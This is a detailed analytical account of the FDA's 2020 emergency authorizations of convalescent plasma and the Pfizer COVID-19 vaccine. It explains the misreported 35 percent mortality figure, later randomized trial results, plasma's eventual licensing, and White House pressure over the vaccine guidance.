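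On the evening of 23 August, Trump told reporters that the FDA had found plasma "safe and very effective". The authorization letter was more cautious. In the version reissued that November to add another antibody test, the FDA (2020) warned that plasma "should not be considered a new standard of care", urged doctors to enroll patients in trials, and prohibited promotional material that described plasma as safe or effective.

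### What the 35 percent meant

Trump, Azar and Hahn all cited a figure of 35 percent at the White House that evening. Trump claimed that plasma had "proven to reduce mortality by 35 percent". Hahn, a former cancer doctor, said that if the data held up, then of 100 people sick with COVID-19, "35 would have been saved because of the administration of plasma".

The mistake is easiest to see in simpler figures from the Mayo program, whose investigators compared 35,322 patients by how soon they received plasma. BioPharma Dive reported that 8.7 percent of those who received it within three days of diagnosis died within a week, compared with 11.9 percent of those who received it later.

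The absolute risk reduction is the difference between the two rates, 11.9 − 8.7 = 3.2 percentage points, or about 3 fewer deaths per 100 patients. The relative risk reduction is that difference divided by the higher rate, 3.2 ÷ 11.9, or about 27 percent. Both describe the same result, but 27 percent sounds much larger than 3 in 100. Even if the timing caused the whole difference, doctors would have to treat about 31 patients early instead of late to prevent one death in the first week.

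The relative difference is also easy to miscalculate by dividing by the wrong number. Hoffman and Fox (2020), in *FDA commissioner defends authorization of convalescent plasma*, gave it as about 37 percent, which is 3.2 divided by 8.7, the lower rate.

The 35 percent figure came from somewhere else. Deccan Herald's *FDA grossly misrepresented blood plasma data, scientists say* noted that it did not appear in the authorization letter or the FDA's memorandum, and that Casadevall, one of the Mayo study's main authors, did not know its source. Marks had given Hahn the figure in an email on 22 August, describing it as an improvement in seven-day survival for patients who were not on ventilators, were under 80, and received strong plasma within three days. But HHS's request gives seven-day figures for those patients that imply a reduction in deaths of about 44 percent.

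An FDA spokeswoman instead directed a reporter to a survival chart in HHS's request, which covered the same narrow group but followed them for 30 days. The chart gave no exact figures, but about 76 percent of patients seemed to survive after strong plasma and about 63 percent after weak plasma. That would mean about 24 deaths per 100 patients instead of 37, a relative reduction of 35 percent. Hoffman and Fox attributed the figure to a comparison over one week between plasma with the highest antibody levels and weaker plasma. In each of these accounts, the figure comes from comparing patients who all received plasma.

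| Comparison | Death rates | Fewer deaths per 100 | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma within 3 days of diagnosis or later | 8.7% and 11.9% at 7 days | 3.2 | 27% |
| Strong or weak plasma, all patients analyzed | No difference at 7 days | None | None |
| Strong or weak plasma, patients not on ventilators | 11% and 14% at 7 days | 3 | 21% |
| Strong or weak plasma, patients not on ventilators, under 80 and treated within 3 days | 6.3% and 11.3% at 7 days | 5 | 44% |
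| The same patients, read from the chart | About 24% and 37% at 30 days | 13 | 35% |

Hahn made three errors. He treated a relative reduction as an absolute one, applied a result from a small group of hospital patients to everyone with the disease, and implied a comparison with people who had received no plasma. His figure of 35 lives saved per 100 patients was impossible even for the Mayo patients as a whole, because only about 27 percent of those treated late died within a month.

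For people with COVID-19 in general, the benefit would be even smaller. If 1 percent of them would otherwise die, a 35 percent relative reduction in deaths would save about 1 person in 290. The word "survival" was also misleading. Survival in the chart rose from 63 to 76 percent, a relative improvement of about 21 percent, while deaths fell by 35 percent.

### Why the correct figure could still mislead

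Critics used the Mayo timing data to correct Hahn. CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota, reported scientists' calculation that plasma would save 3.2 people in 100, not 35. The arithmetic was right, but the data could not show that plasma saved anyone, because both groups had received it. At best, the comparison showed that early plasma was better than late plasma.

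It might not have shown even that. The investigators counted seven days from the transfusion, so the week fell at a later and possibly more dangerous stage of the illness for patients treated late. Some doctors may have turned to plasma only when a patient was getting worse. Care also changed during the program. HHS noted that patients who enrolled later were less ill when they joined and more likely to receive steroids and the antiviral remdesivir.

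Changes over time could produce the entire difference. Suppose that plasma is useless, that 14 percent of patients die in the spring and 6 percent in the summer, and that hospitals become faster at giving plasma:

| Invented example | Spring patients | Summer patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early plasma | 300 | 700 | 84 | 8.4% |
| Late plasma | 700 | 300 | 116 | 11.6% |

Early plasma seems to save 3.2 lives per 100 patients, exactly the gap in the Mayo data, although it has no effect. The Mayo investigators adjusted for some differences between patients and still found an association between early treatment and lower mortality, but unrecorded differences could explain it.

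### The correction and its cost

Hahn had prepared for the press conference with Emily Miller, a former One America News Network reporter. Days earlier, at the White House's insistence, the FDA had made her its head of media affairs, a job that a career official normally holds. Hahn told the House panel that it was not clear he could have refused her appointment. In a 23 August email about his talking points, he wrote, "I like 35% increase in survival", and Miller advised him to "message positive always". Hahn chose the number himself from a career scientist's email, so the White House is not solely responsible for it.

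Not everyone involved wanted to mislead the public. After Hahn's call with Trump on 22 August, Hahn's chief of staff warned HHS officials that the president had made "a lot of false remarks" about plasma and that they needed to get his talking points right. FDA staff still titled their press release "Another Achievement in Administration's Fight Against Pandemic", and an official Twitter account that Miller controlled still claimed that plasma had benefited 35 percent of patients.

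Scientists objected at once. Robert Califf, who had led the FDA under President Barack Obama, called on Hahn to correct himself. On the evening of 24 August, Hahn tweeted that the criticism was "entirely justified" and that he should have described a relative reduction in risk, not an absolute one. He acted on the advice of Wayne Pines, a communications consultant to the FDA, and did not clear the apology through the administration's usual channels.

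The apology corrected only one of his errors. A reader could still have thought that plasma cut deaths by 35 percent compared with no plasma. BuzzFeed News' *An NIH Panel Said There's No Good Data* noted that the FDA described the comparison more clearly in a separate statement.

Some officials were angry that Hahn had apologized. Alexander wrote to him the next day that he had "no correction to make". Hahn moved Miller to another position, on the grounds that she had become the subject of news coverage herself and that her team was in turmoil. HHS then directed the FDA to cancel Pines's contract, and the House panel thought this may have been retaliation for his advice. Trump and Azar never corrected their own statements.

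### What pressure changed

Hahn denied that politics had influenced the authorization. He tweeted that the decision "was made entirely by FDA scientists" and that it rested on data submitted a few weeks earlier. His account of the data was not quite right, since HHS had filed its request only eleven days before the authorization, and Marks had reported the latest analysis the night before. But there is good evidence for his claim about who made the decision. The FDA was preparing to authorize plasma before Collins objected, and Marks stated publicly that the evidence "more than adequately met" the standard. In March, HHS leaders had overruled government scientists who advised against distributing chloroquine, but no evidence has emerged that the FDA's own scientists advised against authorizing plasma.

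Marks's support does not prove that the agency was free of pressure, because he too had been discussing the schedule with White House officials. Trump took some of the credit, telling reporters that there might have been a holdup but "we broke the logjam over the last week". He had a political reason to boast, so his remark is weak evidence of what happened inside the FDA. The standard is loose enough that it is hard to be certain, but most likely the FDA's scientists believed plasma qualified and would have told Hahn so even without pressure.

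The evidence of pressure on the timing is much stronger. The reported deadline, the texts about Meadows, the tweet and Hahn's call all concern when the FDA would act. The president made it harder for the agency to let the NIH's objection delay the decision further, though he did not make it act earlier than it had first planned. The Infectious Diseases Society of America wanted randomized data before wider use, and Kinch expected some results within weeks. *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* later reported no difference in deaths between plasma and usual care, so the FDA might have decided differently if it had waited for randomized results. Pressure to decide quickly can therefore determine the decision even when nobody tells the scientists what to conclude.

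Politics most clearly shaped how officials presented the authorization. The White House arranged the press conference for the eve of the Republican convention, and the president and the health secretary presented a tentative finding as a breakthrough. Section 564 did not require the press conference or the breakthrough claim, which the FDA's own letter contradicted.

Kinch argues that the spectacle also harmed plasma's reputation. He generally disliked emergency authorizations and thought Trump had forced this one, but he worried that critics of the president would dismiss a promising treatment along with the hype. His co-author, Jeffrey Henderson, had promoted plasma to military medical officials, so the two were not neutral. But they were right that critics largely overlooked the difference between strong and weak plasma, which was better evidence than the timing data. Casadevall also thought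 plasma was very likely reducing deaths, though he acknowledged to BNN Bloomberg (2020) that a randomized trial was missing. But the NIH's treatment guidelines panel reported on 1 September that there were not enough data to show that plasma worked.

Kinch also described the EUA as mostly a continuation of existing practice with less paperwork, since more than 70,000 patients had already received plasma. Doctors had reason to welcome less paperwork. One who commented on the NEJM article called the program's data entry "incredibly burdensome" and unpaid. But the paperwork was also how the government learned what happened to the patients. The Mayo program stopped enrolling after the authorization. Under the EUA, hospitals had to report serious adverse events and keep records of the patients they treated, but they did not have to routinely report whether those patients survived.

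## What controlled trials later found about convalescent plasma

When the FDA authorized plasma in August 2020, nobody knew whether patients who received it did better than those who did not. Within five months, Britain's RECOVERY trial found that hospitalized patients who received it did no better. Trials in people at an earlier stage of the illness had more encouraging results. The FDA eventually licensed plasma, but only for patients with weak immune systems, a group that none of the large trials had set out to study.

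### Trials in hospital patients

RECOVERY tested plasma the same way it had tested hydroxychloroquine. From May 2020 to January 2021, its investigators randomly assigned 5,795 hospital patients to plasma and 5,763 to usual care. Within 28 days, 24 percent of each group had died, according to *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*. The ratio of the death rates was 1.00, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.07. Even at the favorable end of that interval, plasma would have prevented fewer than 2 deaths per 100 patients.

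Weak plasma can't explain the result, because RECOVERY accepted only donations that scored at least 6.0 on a commercial antibody test, while the FDA counted 3.5 as strong on the same test, and most patients received two units from different donors. Late treatment is a more plausible explanation, since half of the patients had been ill for nine days or more. But plasma also didn't reduce deaths among patients who joined within four days of falling ill, and there were more of them than in all earlier plasma trials combined. Nor did it clearly help the 38 percent of tested patients who had no detectable antibodies. Of these, 32 percent died with plasma and 34 percent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

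RECOVERY was large enough to change the overall estimate of plasma's effect. Ten earlier randomized trials, with 1,495 patients in total, had suggested that plasma reduced deaths by 23 percent, a result just short of statistical significance. When the RECOVERY investigators added their own patients, the estimated reduction fell to 2 percent. The safety board of a smaller trial, reported in *A randomized placebo-controlled trial of convalescent plasma for adults hospitalized with COVID-19*, recommended that it stop enrolling in March 2021 because RECOVERY's findings made it very unlikely to produce a useful result.

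REMAP-CAP, an international trial, studied critically ill adults at 129 sites in four countries. *Effect of Convalescent Plasma on Organ Support-Free Days in Critically Ill Patients*, by Estcourt, Turgeon and colleagues, compared 1,084 patients assigned to plasma rich in antibodies with 916 assigned to none. The investigators counted the days over three weeks that each patient was alive and without organ support, such as a ventilator. Plasma made little difference to this count, and 37.3 percent of its recipients died in the hospital, compared with 38.4 percent of the others. The investigators had agreed to stop once they were 95 percent sure that any benefit was too small to matter, and by the end they were 99.4 percent sure.

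A third trial, CONCOR-1, had slightly worse results for plasma. *Convalescent plasma for hospitalized patients with COVID-19* (Bégin, Callum and colleagues, 2021) describes how 940 patients at 72 hospital sites in Canada, the United States and Brazil were randomly assigned to plasma or usual care in a two-to-one ratio. Within 30 days, 32.4 percent of the plasma group had died or needed a breathing tube, compared with 28.0 percent of the usual-care group. Chance could explain that gap, but it was a less likely explanation for the difference in serious adverse events, which affected 33.4 percent of the plasma group and 26.4 percent of the usual-care group. Most of these events were worsening breathing problems.

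CONCOR-1 also helped answer whether strong plasma helped patients or weak plasma harmed them, which the Mayo Clinic program had left open. Its plasma also varied in strength, because its four blood suppliers used different antibody standards, but unlike the Mayo program it had a comparison group. Bégin and colleagues estimated that plasma as weak as Mayo's weak units raised the odds of death or intubation by 49 percent, while plasma as strong as Mayo's strong units lowered them by 9 percent. By these estimates, strong plasma had looked better mostly because weak plasma did harm. One supplier had issued the same plasma that hospitals used under the American EUA, and patients who received it did worse than those on usual care.

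These estimates are uncertain because the analysis was exploratory and the confidence intervals for both weak and strong plasma were consistent with no effect. Villa (2024), an FDA physician who later reviewed plasma for a license, called the idea speculation in *Clinical Review Memo* and noted that other studies had not observed the same pattern. Harm from weak plasma remains unproven, but CONCOR-1 made it harder to read the Mayo comparison as evidence that plasma saved lives.

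### Trials in people who had just fallen ill

*Efficacy of COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma Based on Antibody Concentration* describes two of the first outpatient trials, which had conflicting results. In one, Libster and colleagues gave plasma with high antibody levels or a placebo to 160 older patients within 72 hours of their first mild symptoms, and fewer of those given plasma became seriously ill. In the other, C3PO, Korley and colleagues enrolled 511 patients aged 50 or over who came to emergency departments within a week of falling ill. Plasma did not stop the disease from progressing, and five patients who received it died, compared with one on placebo. The investigators had planned to enroll 900 patients but stopped early because a benefit looked unlikely.

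The largest outpatient trial, led from Johns Hopkins University, supported the use of convalescent plasma. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Early Outpatient COVID-19 Treatment with High-Titer Convalescent Plasma* (Sullivan, Gebo and colleagues, 2021) compared 592 people given antibody-rich plasma with 589 given ordinary plasma, typically six days after their first symptoms. Within 28 days, 2.9 percent of those who received antibody-rich plasma were hospitalized with COVID-19, compared with 6.3 percent of the others. Doctors would have to treat about 29 people to keep one out of the hospital. All three deaths were in the control group, but three deaths are too few to show an effect on survival.

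Arturo Casadevall, who had started the American campaign for plasma, was one of the investigators. The trial's design limited how much the investigators' hopes could affect the result. Patients and doctors didn't know which plasma each patient received, and neither did the three physicians who decided which hospital stays were due to COVID-19.

Sullivan and colleagues argued that C3PO had tested plasma too late. A quarter of the C3PO patients who went into the hospital did so during the emergency visit at which they enrolled, before the antibodies could have had much effect. The criticism is reasonable, though it comes from a rival team. *Prospective individual patient data meta-analysis of two randomized trials on convalescent plasma* pooled two other outpatient trials and found no clear benefit among 797 people aged 50 or over. The estimate was most favorable for people who had had symptoms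 for five days or less, but chance could explain even that result.

*COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma Outpatient Therapy to Prevent Outpatient Hospitalization* (Levine, Fukuta and colleagues, 2022) pooled the individual records from all five trials. Villa reports that plasma reduced hospital admissions by 3.7 per 100 people (confidence interval 1.3 to 6.0). The benefit seemed larger when patients were treated early and with plasma high in antibodies.

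| Trial | Patients | Outcome | With strong or mixed plasma | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECOVERY | 11,558 in the hospital | Death within 28 days | 24% | 24% |
| REMAP-CAP | 2,000 critically ill | Death in the hospital | 37.3% | 38.4% |
| CONCOR-1 | 921 in the hospital, with known outcomes | Death or intubation within 30 days | 32.4% | 28.0% |
| Johns Hopkins trial | 1,181 outpatients | Hospital admission for COVID-19 within 28 days | 2.9% | 6.3% |
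| Five outpatient trials combined | 2,620 outpatients | Hospital admission for any reason | 8.5% | 12.2% |

### Why timing and strength matter

Antibodies act on the virus, which multiplies rapidly in the first days of the illness. By the time a patient needs oxygen, inflammation causes much of the damage, and blocking the virus does little to reverse it. Most patients have also begun to make their own antibodies by then, and in RECOVERY, 62 percent of those tested already had them.

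The concentration of antibodies in donated plasma matters partly because transfusion dilutes them. A unit of about 250 milliliters mixes with roughly three liters of the patient's own plasma, which reduces the concentration of the donor's antibodies about 13-fold. Plasma from a donor with few antibodies therefore adds very little to the patient's supply.

Results from monoclonal antibodies, which are manufactured copies of a single antibody, support this explanation. According to Sullivan and colleagues, these antibodies reduced medical visits by 50 to 70 percent in trials that treated people soon after symptoms began.

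The evidence is less clear on whether early treatment also helps hospitalized patients. Villa cites an analysis of 27 hospital trials in which plasma reduced deaths by 24 percent among patients who received it within seven days of their first symptoms. RECOVERY found no such benefit even within four days. Patients hospitalized after only four days may have an unusually fast-moving illness, so days since the first symptom may be a poor guide to how far it has advanced.

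### From emergency authorization to license

The 2020 EUA covered only hospital patients, the group that the main data came from. The large trials later found no benefit in that group, though plasma did seem to help outpatients, whom the EUA had left out.

RECOVERY, the first large trial to report a result, stopped enrolling patients for plasma on 15 January 2021 and published its preliminary finding. The FDA responded quickly. On 4 February it withdrew authorization for weak plasma and restricted strong plasma to hospital patients who were early in the disease or had impaired antibody immunity (Mezher, 2021, *FDA narrows convalescent plasma EUA*). The FDA now said that plasma "has not been associated with clinical benefit" late in the illness (FDAnews, *FDA Amends Emergency Use Authorization for COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma*).

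The FDA did not revoke plasma's authorization, although it had revoked hydroxychloroquine's ten days after RECOVERY's announcement about that drug. The case for keeping plasma's was stronger, because the theory predicted that plasma would fail in late illness but might still work earlier. However, RECOVERY's full results, published in March 2021, gave little support for treating ordinary hospital patients early, and the EUA still allowed this until the end of the year.

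On 28 December 2021 the FDA limited the authorization to patients with diseases or treatments that suppress the immune system, and allowed them to receive plasma outside the hospital. In July 2024 the agency published guidance on how blood banks could apply for a full license for this use. The first approval the agency mentions came on 10 December 2024.

The EUA ended on 27 August 2025, two weeks after the HHS office of the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response asked for its withdrawal. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization Revoked* (2025) explains that licensed plasma was now available for the same patients, that few people were still receiving plasma under the EUA, and that licensed supplies should meet the need. Vinay Prasad signed the revocation letter as head of the FDA's biologics center. In August 2020, as an outside critic, he had called the lack of a proper comparison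 in the plasma data "precisely a regulatory failure", in a tweet reproduced in the Lown Institute's *The convalescent plasma roller coaster*. The FDA also withdrew older guidance on investigational plasma, according to *REGULATORY UPDATE* (2025), a notice from AABB, the blood banks' association. As of 2026, plasma is a licensed treatment for a narrow group of patients.

### The evidence for patients with weak immune systems

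A license requires substantial evidence, and the direct evidence for patients with weak immune systems is thin. Villa, who assessed an application from the blood bank OneBlood, relied partly on a review that linked plasma to fewer deaths among such patients in hospital. The review's three randomized trials had only 214 participants in total. Another 1,560 came from studies that matched treated patients with similar untreated ones, which can have the same kind of bias that spoiled the Detroit hydroxychloroquine study. REMAP-CAP found an 89.8 percent probability that plasma helped its 126 patients with weak immune systems, but Medical Brief noted that this was too few patients to draw a conclusion.

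Villa's recommendation depended on combining this evidence with the outpatient trials, which showed that strong plasma can work while the virus is multiplying and the patient has few antibodies. This period may last for weeks in people whose immune systems cannot make antibodies properly, so plasma has more time to help. A separate FDA review of another application made the same recommendation.

These patients also had few alternatives. By 2024, every monoclonal antibody that the FDA had authorized for treating COVID-19 had become ineffective against new variants, and a common antiviral pill interacts badly with many other medicines. Plasma can stay effective as the virus changes because its donors have recently recovered from the variants in circulation. OneBlood planned to use donors who were vaccinated and had been infected within the previous six months, and its plasma was much stronger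 than the EUA had required. The case for the license is reasonable, but it relies more on extrapolation than the phrase "substantial evidence" might suggest.

### What broad access cost in knowledge

By 13 August 2020, ten days before the EUA, the Mayo program had given more than 90,000 hospital patients access to plasma (Serebrov, 2020, *EUA broadens access to plasma in U.S., raises questions about trial enrollment*). The final total was more than 100,000. Bégin and colleagues put it at over half a million, but that figure probably includes patients who received plasma later under the EUA. Even on the lower figure, the program enrolled more than 60 times as many patients as the ten randomized trials that preceded RECOVERY's result combined.

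American researchers said the Mayo program made their trials harder to fill. The Lown Institute quotes a *New York Times* report that many patients and doctors, knowing they could get plasma through the program, were "unwilling to risk receiving a placebo". This evidence is secondhand and does not measure how many volunteers the trials lost, but it fits what plasma's own advocates had feared in the spring.

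Britain's RECOVERY trial recruited quickly because it was part of ordinary care. It ran in 177 National Health Service hospital organizations, with support from a national research network, and accepted hospital patients of any age unless a doctor thought the trial would put them at significant risk. Local staff entered a few details on a website, which assigned the treatment. They later completed a short form on early safety and another when the patient left the hospital, died or reached 28 days. The investigators took further information from routine health records. The country's four blood services supplied the plasma. Fewer than 1 percent of the usual-care patients received any, so crossover between the groups barely affected the comparison.

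Both the Mayo program and RECOVERY required little paperwork, but RECOVERY also assigned treatment at random through its website. The United States would have had difficulty copying this because its hospitals have many separate owners and had no equivalent national trial to join.

Trials were already struggling to recruit before the EUA was issued, so expanded access contributed more to the problem than the EUA did. The EUA may have made recruitment even harder by suggesting that the government had found plasma effective, as the Lown Institute warned that week. But hospital patients could already get plasma, and the evidence that the EUA had an additional effect is mainly predictions like this one.

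Both routes were for people in the hospital, so neither competed directly with the outpatient trials. Sullivan and colleagues still needed 16 months to enroll 1,225 people. They reported that monoclonal antibodies, which became available in November 2020, steadily reduced the number of people eligible for their trial. Those drugs had their own EUAs, supported by trial data. Early access to a treatment can therefore slow research on its competitors even when the treatment works.

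### How well the program's own data held up

The program's defenders can reply that it was never designed to show whether plasma worked, and that it produced useful information about safety and dose. The trial results are mostly consistent with its data on transfusion safety. The program recorded serious transfusion reactions at a rate of 0.53 percent. Villa compares this with an analysis of 39 randomized trials that found treatment-related serious adverse events in about 0.5 percent of plasma recipients, and no overall increase in serious adverse events relative to the control groups. OneBlood cited the program's data in its license application, and the FDA accepted the data.

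However, a program without a comparison group can detect only the harms that doctors attribute to the treatment. Most of the additional adverse events in CONCOR-1 were breathing problems, which doctors would expect in any patient with severe COVID-19. If plasma had caused such problems in the Mayo program, doctors would probably have blamed the disease. It took randomized trials to show that the excess in CONCOR-1 was not a general pattern.

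The dose data also helped the FDA define strong plasma, and the trials were consistent with the finding that strong plasma is better than weak. Bégin and colleagues combined 16 trials. In those that used only strong plasma, the estimated risk of death was 3 percent lower than in the comparison groups, and in those that also accepted weaker plasma it was 25 percent higher, though chance could explain either figure.

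## The vaccine guidance dispute and the FDA's dependence on the White House

The FDA was much stricter with vaccines than it had been with plasma. In the summer of 2020 it began telling manufacturers that it would want results from a large randomized trial, with about two months of follow-up, before it authorized a vaccine. Section 564 did not require this. White House officials delayed the guidance containing these terms, but the FDA eventually published it with the terms intact.

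### A higher bar under the same law

The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) repeats the usual criteria for an EUA, including that a product "may be effective". The agency set a stricter standard through a different criterion, that benefits must outweigh risks. Because a vaccine would go to millions of people, many of them healthy, the FDA wrote that it could find that benefits outweighed risks only with data from at least one well-designed phase 3 trial, the large, late-stage kind that normally supports approval. The trial had to show safety and efficacy "in a clear and compelling manner".

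The earlier comparison of the deaths a treatment causes with those it could avert shows why healthy people call for a higher standard. Suppose, with invented figures, that a side effect kills 1 person in 10,000. A hospital drug that would avert 5 deaths per 100 patients if it worked needs only a 0.2 percent chance of working to justify that risk. A vaccine that worked might avert only 5 deaths per 10,000 people, because most of them would never have become seriously ill, so it needs a 20 percent chance.

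The FDA asked for four main things from a phase 3 trial:

- The vaccine should reduce cases by at least 50 percent, and the lower end of the confidence interval should be above 30 percent.
- The median follow-up should be at least two months after the last dose, so that at least half of the participants had been followed for that long.
- Well over 3,000 vaccinated people should have been followed for serious side effects for at least a month.
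- There should be enough severe cases of COVID-19, generally five or more in the placebo group, to check that the vaccine was not making the disease worse.

The FDA also wanted trials to be far enough along that an EUA would not stop them from finishing. It expected companies to keep their placebo groups going for as long as feasible, and it had set neither of these terms for plasma.

The guidance was not legally binding. The FDA labeled it as recommendations, and a company could propose another approach. But a company that ignored the advice could expect the agency to refuse its request.

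### Why two months

Peter Marks of the FDA's biologics center explained the choice two days after the agency published the guidance. *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance* (Mezher, 2020) reports that Marks was worried about conditions including Guillain-Barré syndrome, which was linked to the 1976 influenza vaccine. These conditions tend to appear within about six weeks to two months of vaccination.

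Krause and Gruber (2020), two of Marks's senior vaccine officials, gave a second reason in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Early antibodies peak two to four weeks after vaccination or sooner, so a vaccine might look excellent in the first month before its protection fades. Two months was the shortest period that could give some confidence that protection was more than very short-lived.

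The choice was still a compromise. The FDA generally requires at least six months of safety follow-up before it licenses a vaccine, and the World Health Organization was proposing three months for its own emergency listing. Hahn said in an interview published by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) that the FDA had estimated how many lives a vaccine with 50 percent efficacy would save if the agency waited 60, 90 or 120 days. It decided that another month of safety data was not worth the additional deaths.

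Longer follow-up helps detect side effects that appear late, but detecting rare ones takes more participants. In a trial of 44,000 people, about 22,000 would receive the vaccine, and half of them, 11,000, would have two months of follow-up. If none of those 11,000 developed a particular late side effect, statisticians could be 95 percent confident only that it affected fewer than about 1 person in 3,700. Among 100 million vaccinated people, that could still mean up to about 27,000 cases. The FDA therefore also asked companies to plan for monitoring people vaccinated under an EUA.

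The requirement for a median of two months' follow-up after the final dose made a vaccine before the election on 3 November practically impossible. Pfizer's trial began in late July, and Roll Call reported that it had enrolled about 30,000 people by the third week of September. The leading vaccines required a second dose three or four weeks after the first. To meet the standard by election day, half the participants would have needed their second dose by 3 September, which meant getting their first dose within roughly three weeks of the trial's start. If enrollment was steady, half of the 30,000 had joined by late August and would reach two months of follow-up in mid to late November. Pfizer applied for its EUA on 20 November.

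Trump concluded that the FDA had chosen the interval to hurt him. By September, the agency certainly knew how the interval would affect the calendar. But if it had mainly wanted delay, it could have adopted the World Health Organization's three months and cited that as an international standard.

### How the White House held up the guidance

Trump had told supporters that a vaccine might arrive "maybe before a special date". Mark Meadows, his chief of staff, asked Hahn to shorten the timetable "as much as possible", according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. Hahn said in his interview that nobody at the White House had asked him for a vaccine by a specific date, and that Trump had asked only for speed, to save lives, but Trump had already indicated in public which date mattered.

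The FDA sent its draft guidance to HHS and the White House in September. HHS officials, including Azar, asked why the agency had chosen 60 days and a median. It was proper for them to ask, because COVID-19 was killing hundreds of Americans a day and Azar legally held the power the FDA was exercising. Hahn told the panel's lawyers that the officials' questions had been much like the lawyers' own.

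On 21 September the draft went to Paul Mango, a deputy chief of staff at HHS, and the FDA expected him to "take a quick look and clear" it. Hahn's chief of staff, Keagan Lenihan, hoped to release it on 23 September, when Hahn was to testify in the Senate. That day, according to press reports cited by the House panel, Meadows called Hahn to say that the White House would not sign off because the guidance would delay a vaccine. That evening Trump told reporters that it sounded like "a political move" and that the White House "may or may not approve it".

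Hahn's testimony about Meadows is milder than the press reports. He said that Meadows questioned the reasoning behind the guidance but did not ask for changes himself. Meadows sent him to discuss it with White House and HHS staff, who did want changes. They objected to the 60 days and suggested adding language about vaccine distribution, which was not the FDA's job. Hahn refused because he thought that the document should stay scientific, and that the press would report any change and the public would trust the vaccine less.

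Marks wrote to Hahn on 29 September that the ambiguity was "creating more problems than a decision one way or the other". He proposed that they decide by the end of the day whether to give up on the guidance. Later that day he sent a colleague a draft appendix to the briefing papers for an advisory committee meeting on 22 October. The appendix summarized the advice the FDA had already given to vaccine makers and described the two-month median in the same words as the guidance.

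The FDA published the briefing papers on 6 October. Hahn had told the White House they were coming but did not ask permission. The disputed term was now on a government website, so there was little point in withholding the guidance. Meadows called Hahn that day to say the White House had approved it, and the FDA issued it within hours of the briefing papers, as RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) reported. Trump called the new rules "just another political hit job" on Twitter and tagged Hahn.

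KUNC's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020) includes a different account from two anonymous administration officials, who said that nobody had blocked the guidance and that it had simply gone through review. Republicans in Congress later criticized the House panel's work as politically motivated, according to Stars and Stripes. Review by HHS and the White House was a normal step, and two weeks is not long for a federal document. But Trump's remark on 23 September, Marks's email and the sudden clearance on 6 October are hard to reconcile with a routine review.

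### The Pfizer authorization

The FDA kept its evidence standard but reviewed the vaccine application quickly. Hahn said the agency normally takes four to six months to review such an application but finished this one in three weeks. Staff had examined much of the data before the application was complete and had planned every step on a chart to remove delays. Hahn thought it was entirely appropriate for the White House to ask how the FDA could go faster. He also conceded that legal and other administrative reviews had sometimes taken longer than necessary.

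The results were far stronger than anything the FDA had seen for hydroxychloroquine or plasma. Pfizer's trial enrolled more than 43,000 people. In the main analysis, 8 vaccinated participants developed COVID-19, compared with 162 who received a placebo, which is an efficacy of about 95 percent. On 10 December the advisory committee discussed the data in public and voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks for people aged 16 and over. That evening Hahn told Meadows that the FDA had decided to go ahead with the EUA.

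Early the next morning, before the agency had announced anything, Trump demanded on Twitter that Hahn "get the dam vaccines out NOW". Meadows texted Hahn three times telling him to call. Hahn told the House panel that Meadows was "very demonstrative" on the phone about wanting the authorization as quickly as possible. Meadows also made an unfinished remark that Hahn thought "could be perhaps related to my position". Hahn asked what he meant, and Meadows hung up.

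Press reports went further and said that Meadows had told Hahn to resign if the FDA did not authorize the vaccine by the end of the day. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis fairly described Hahn's testimony as consistent with those reports, but the testimony does not confirm an ultimatum. The FDA authorized the vaccine later that day.

By the time of the call, the trial was finished, the committee had voted and the FDA had made its decision, so the call could have affected only the timing of the announcement, by hours or perhaps a day or two. It could still do harm, because news of it leaked almost at once and made a well-supported authorization look like the product of a threat.

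### What the White House could use against the FDA

The clearance requirement gave the White House control over the FDA's formal guidance, but the agency could still advise companies informally and describe that advice elsewhere. The FDA got around the requirement because Hahn and Marks were willing to publish without permission. More cautious officials might have kept waiting.

Dismissal was the strongest threat. Meadows did not carry it out, but an unfinished sentence from him was enough to make Hahn wonder whether he would keep his job.

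The administration could also choose some of the people around the commissioner. The White House personnel office and Michael Caputo, who ran public affairs at HHS, recommended political appointees to the FDA, including Emily Miller, the media chief whom Hahn removed after the plasma announcement. Hahn said he had asked what was expected of him but had not tried to reject any of the appointees. He later gave Miller's job to a career official.

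Public attacks affected the FDA's staff, who were harder to remove than the commissioner. Hahn said that their workload had doubled and that Trump's "deep state" tweet in August had hurt morale. He also worried about public confidence, and he did not blame Trump alone. He told the panel he was concerned that Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for vice president, had said she would not take a vaccine on Trump's word, and that Joe Biden had predicted a vaccine would probably not go through all the necessary tests.

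Officials could also ask for a specific product. In July 2020, Trump reportedly discussed oleandrin, a plant extract, at an Oval Office meeting with a vice-chairman of the company behind it. Housing Secretary Ben Carson then raised it with Hahn repeatedly, possibly more than five times. Hahn said that Meadows also gave him some "direction" about it, which he was not free to describe. He referred it to the FDA's drug center, which reviewed the application and gave the company its recommendations. Hahn knew of no EUA for it. White House interest could get a product reviewed, but in this case it could not make up for the lack of data.

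### Why the vaccine standard held

The three authorizations took place under the same law and the same president, but in very different conditions.

| Product | Applicant | Were terms published beforehand? | Did an advisory committee meet? | Randomized evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine, March | BARDA | No | No | None of any size |
| Convalescent plasma, August | HHS | No | No | Two small trials, both stopped early |
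| Pfizer vaccine, December | Pfizer | Yes | Yes | One trial with more than 43,000 participants |

It was hard for the FDA to lower its vaccine standard quietly because companies already knew what it was. With hydroxychloroquine, the agency could accept an optimistic reading of weak studies without visibly departing from a known standard. Shortening the 60-day follow-up period for vaccines would have been an obvious change, and officials would have had to explain it weeks before an election. Krause and Gruber warned that a shorter period could destroy the scientific credibility of any authorization.

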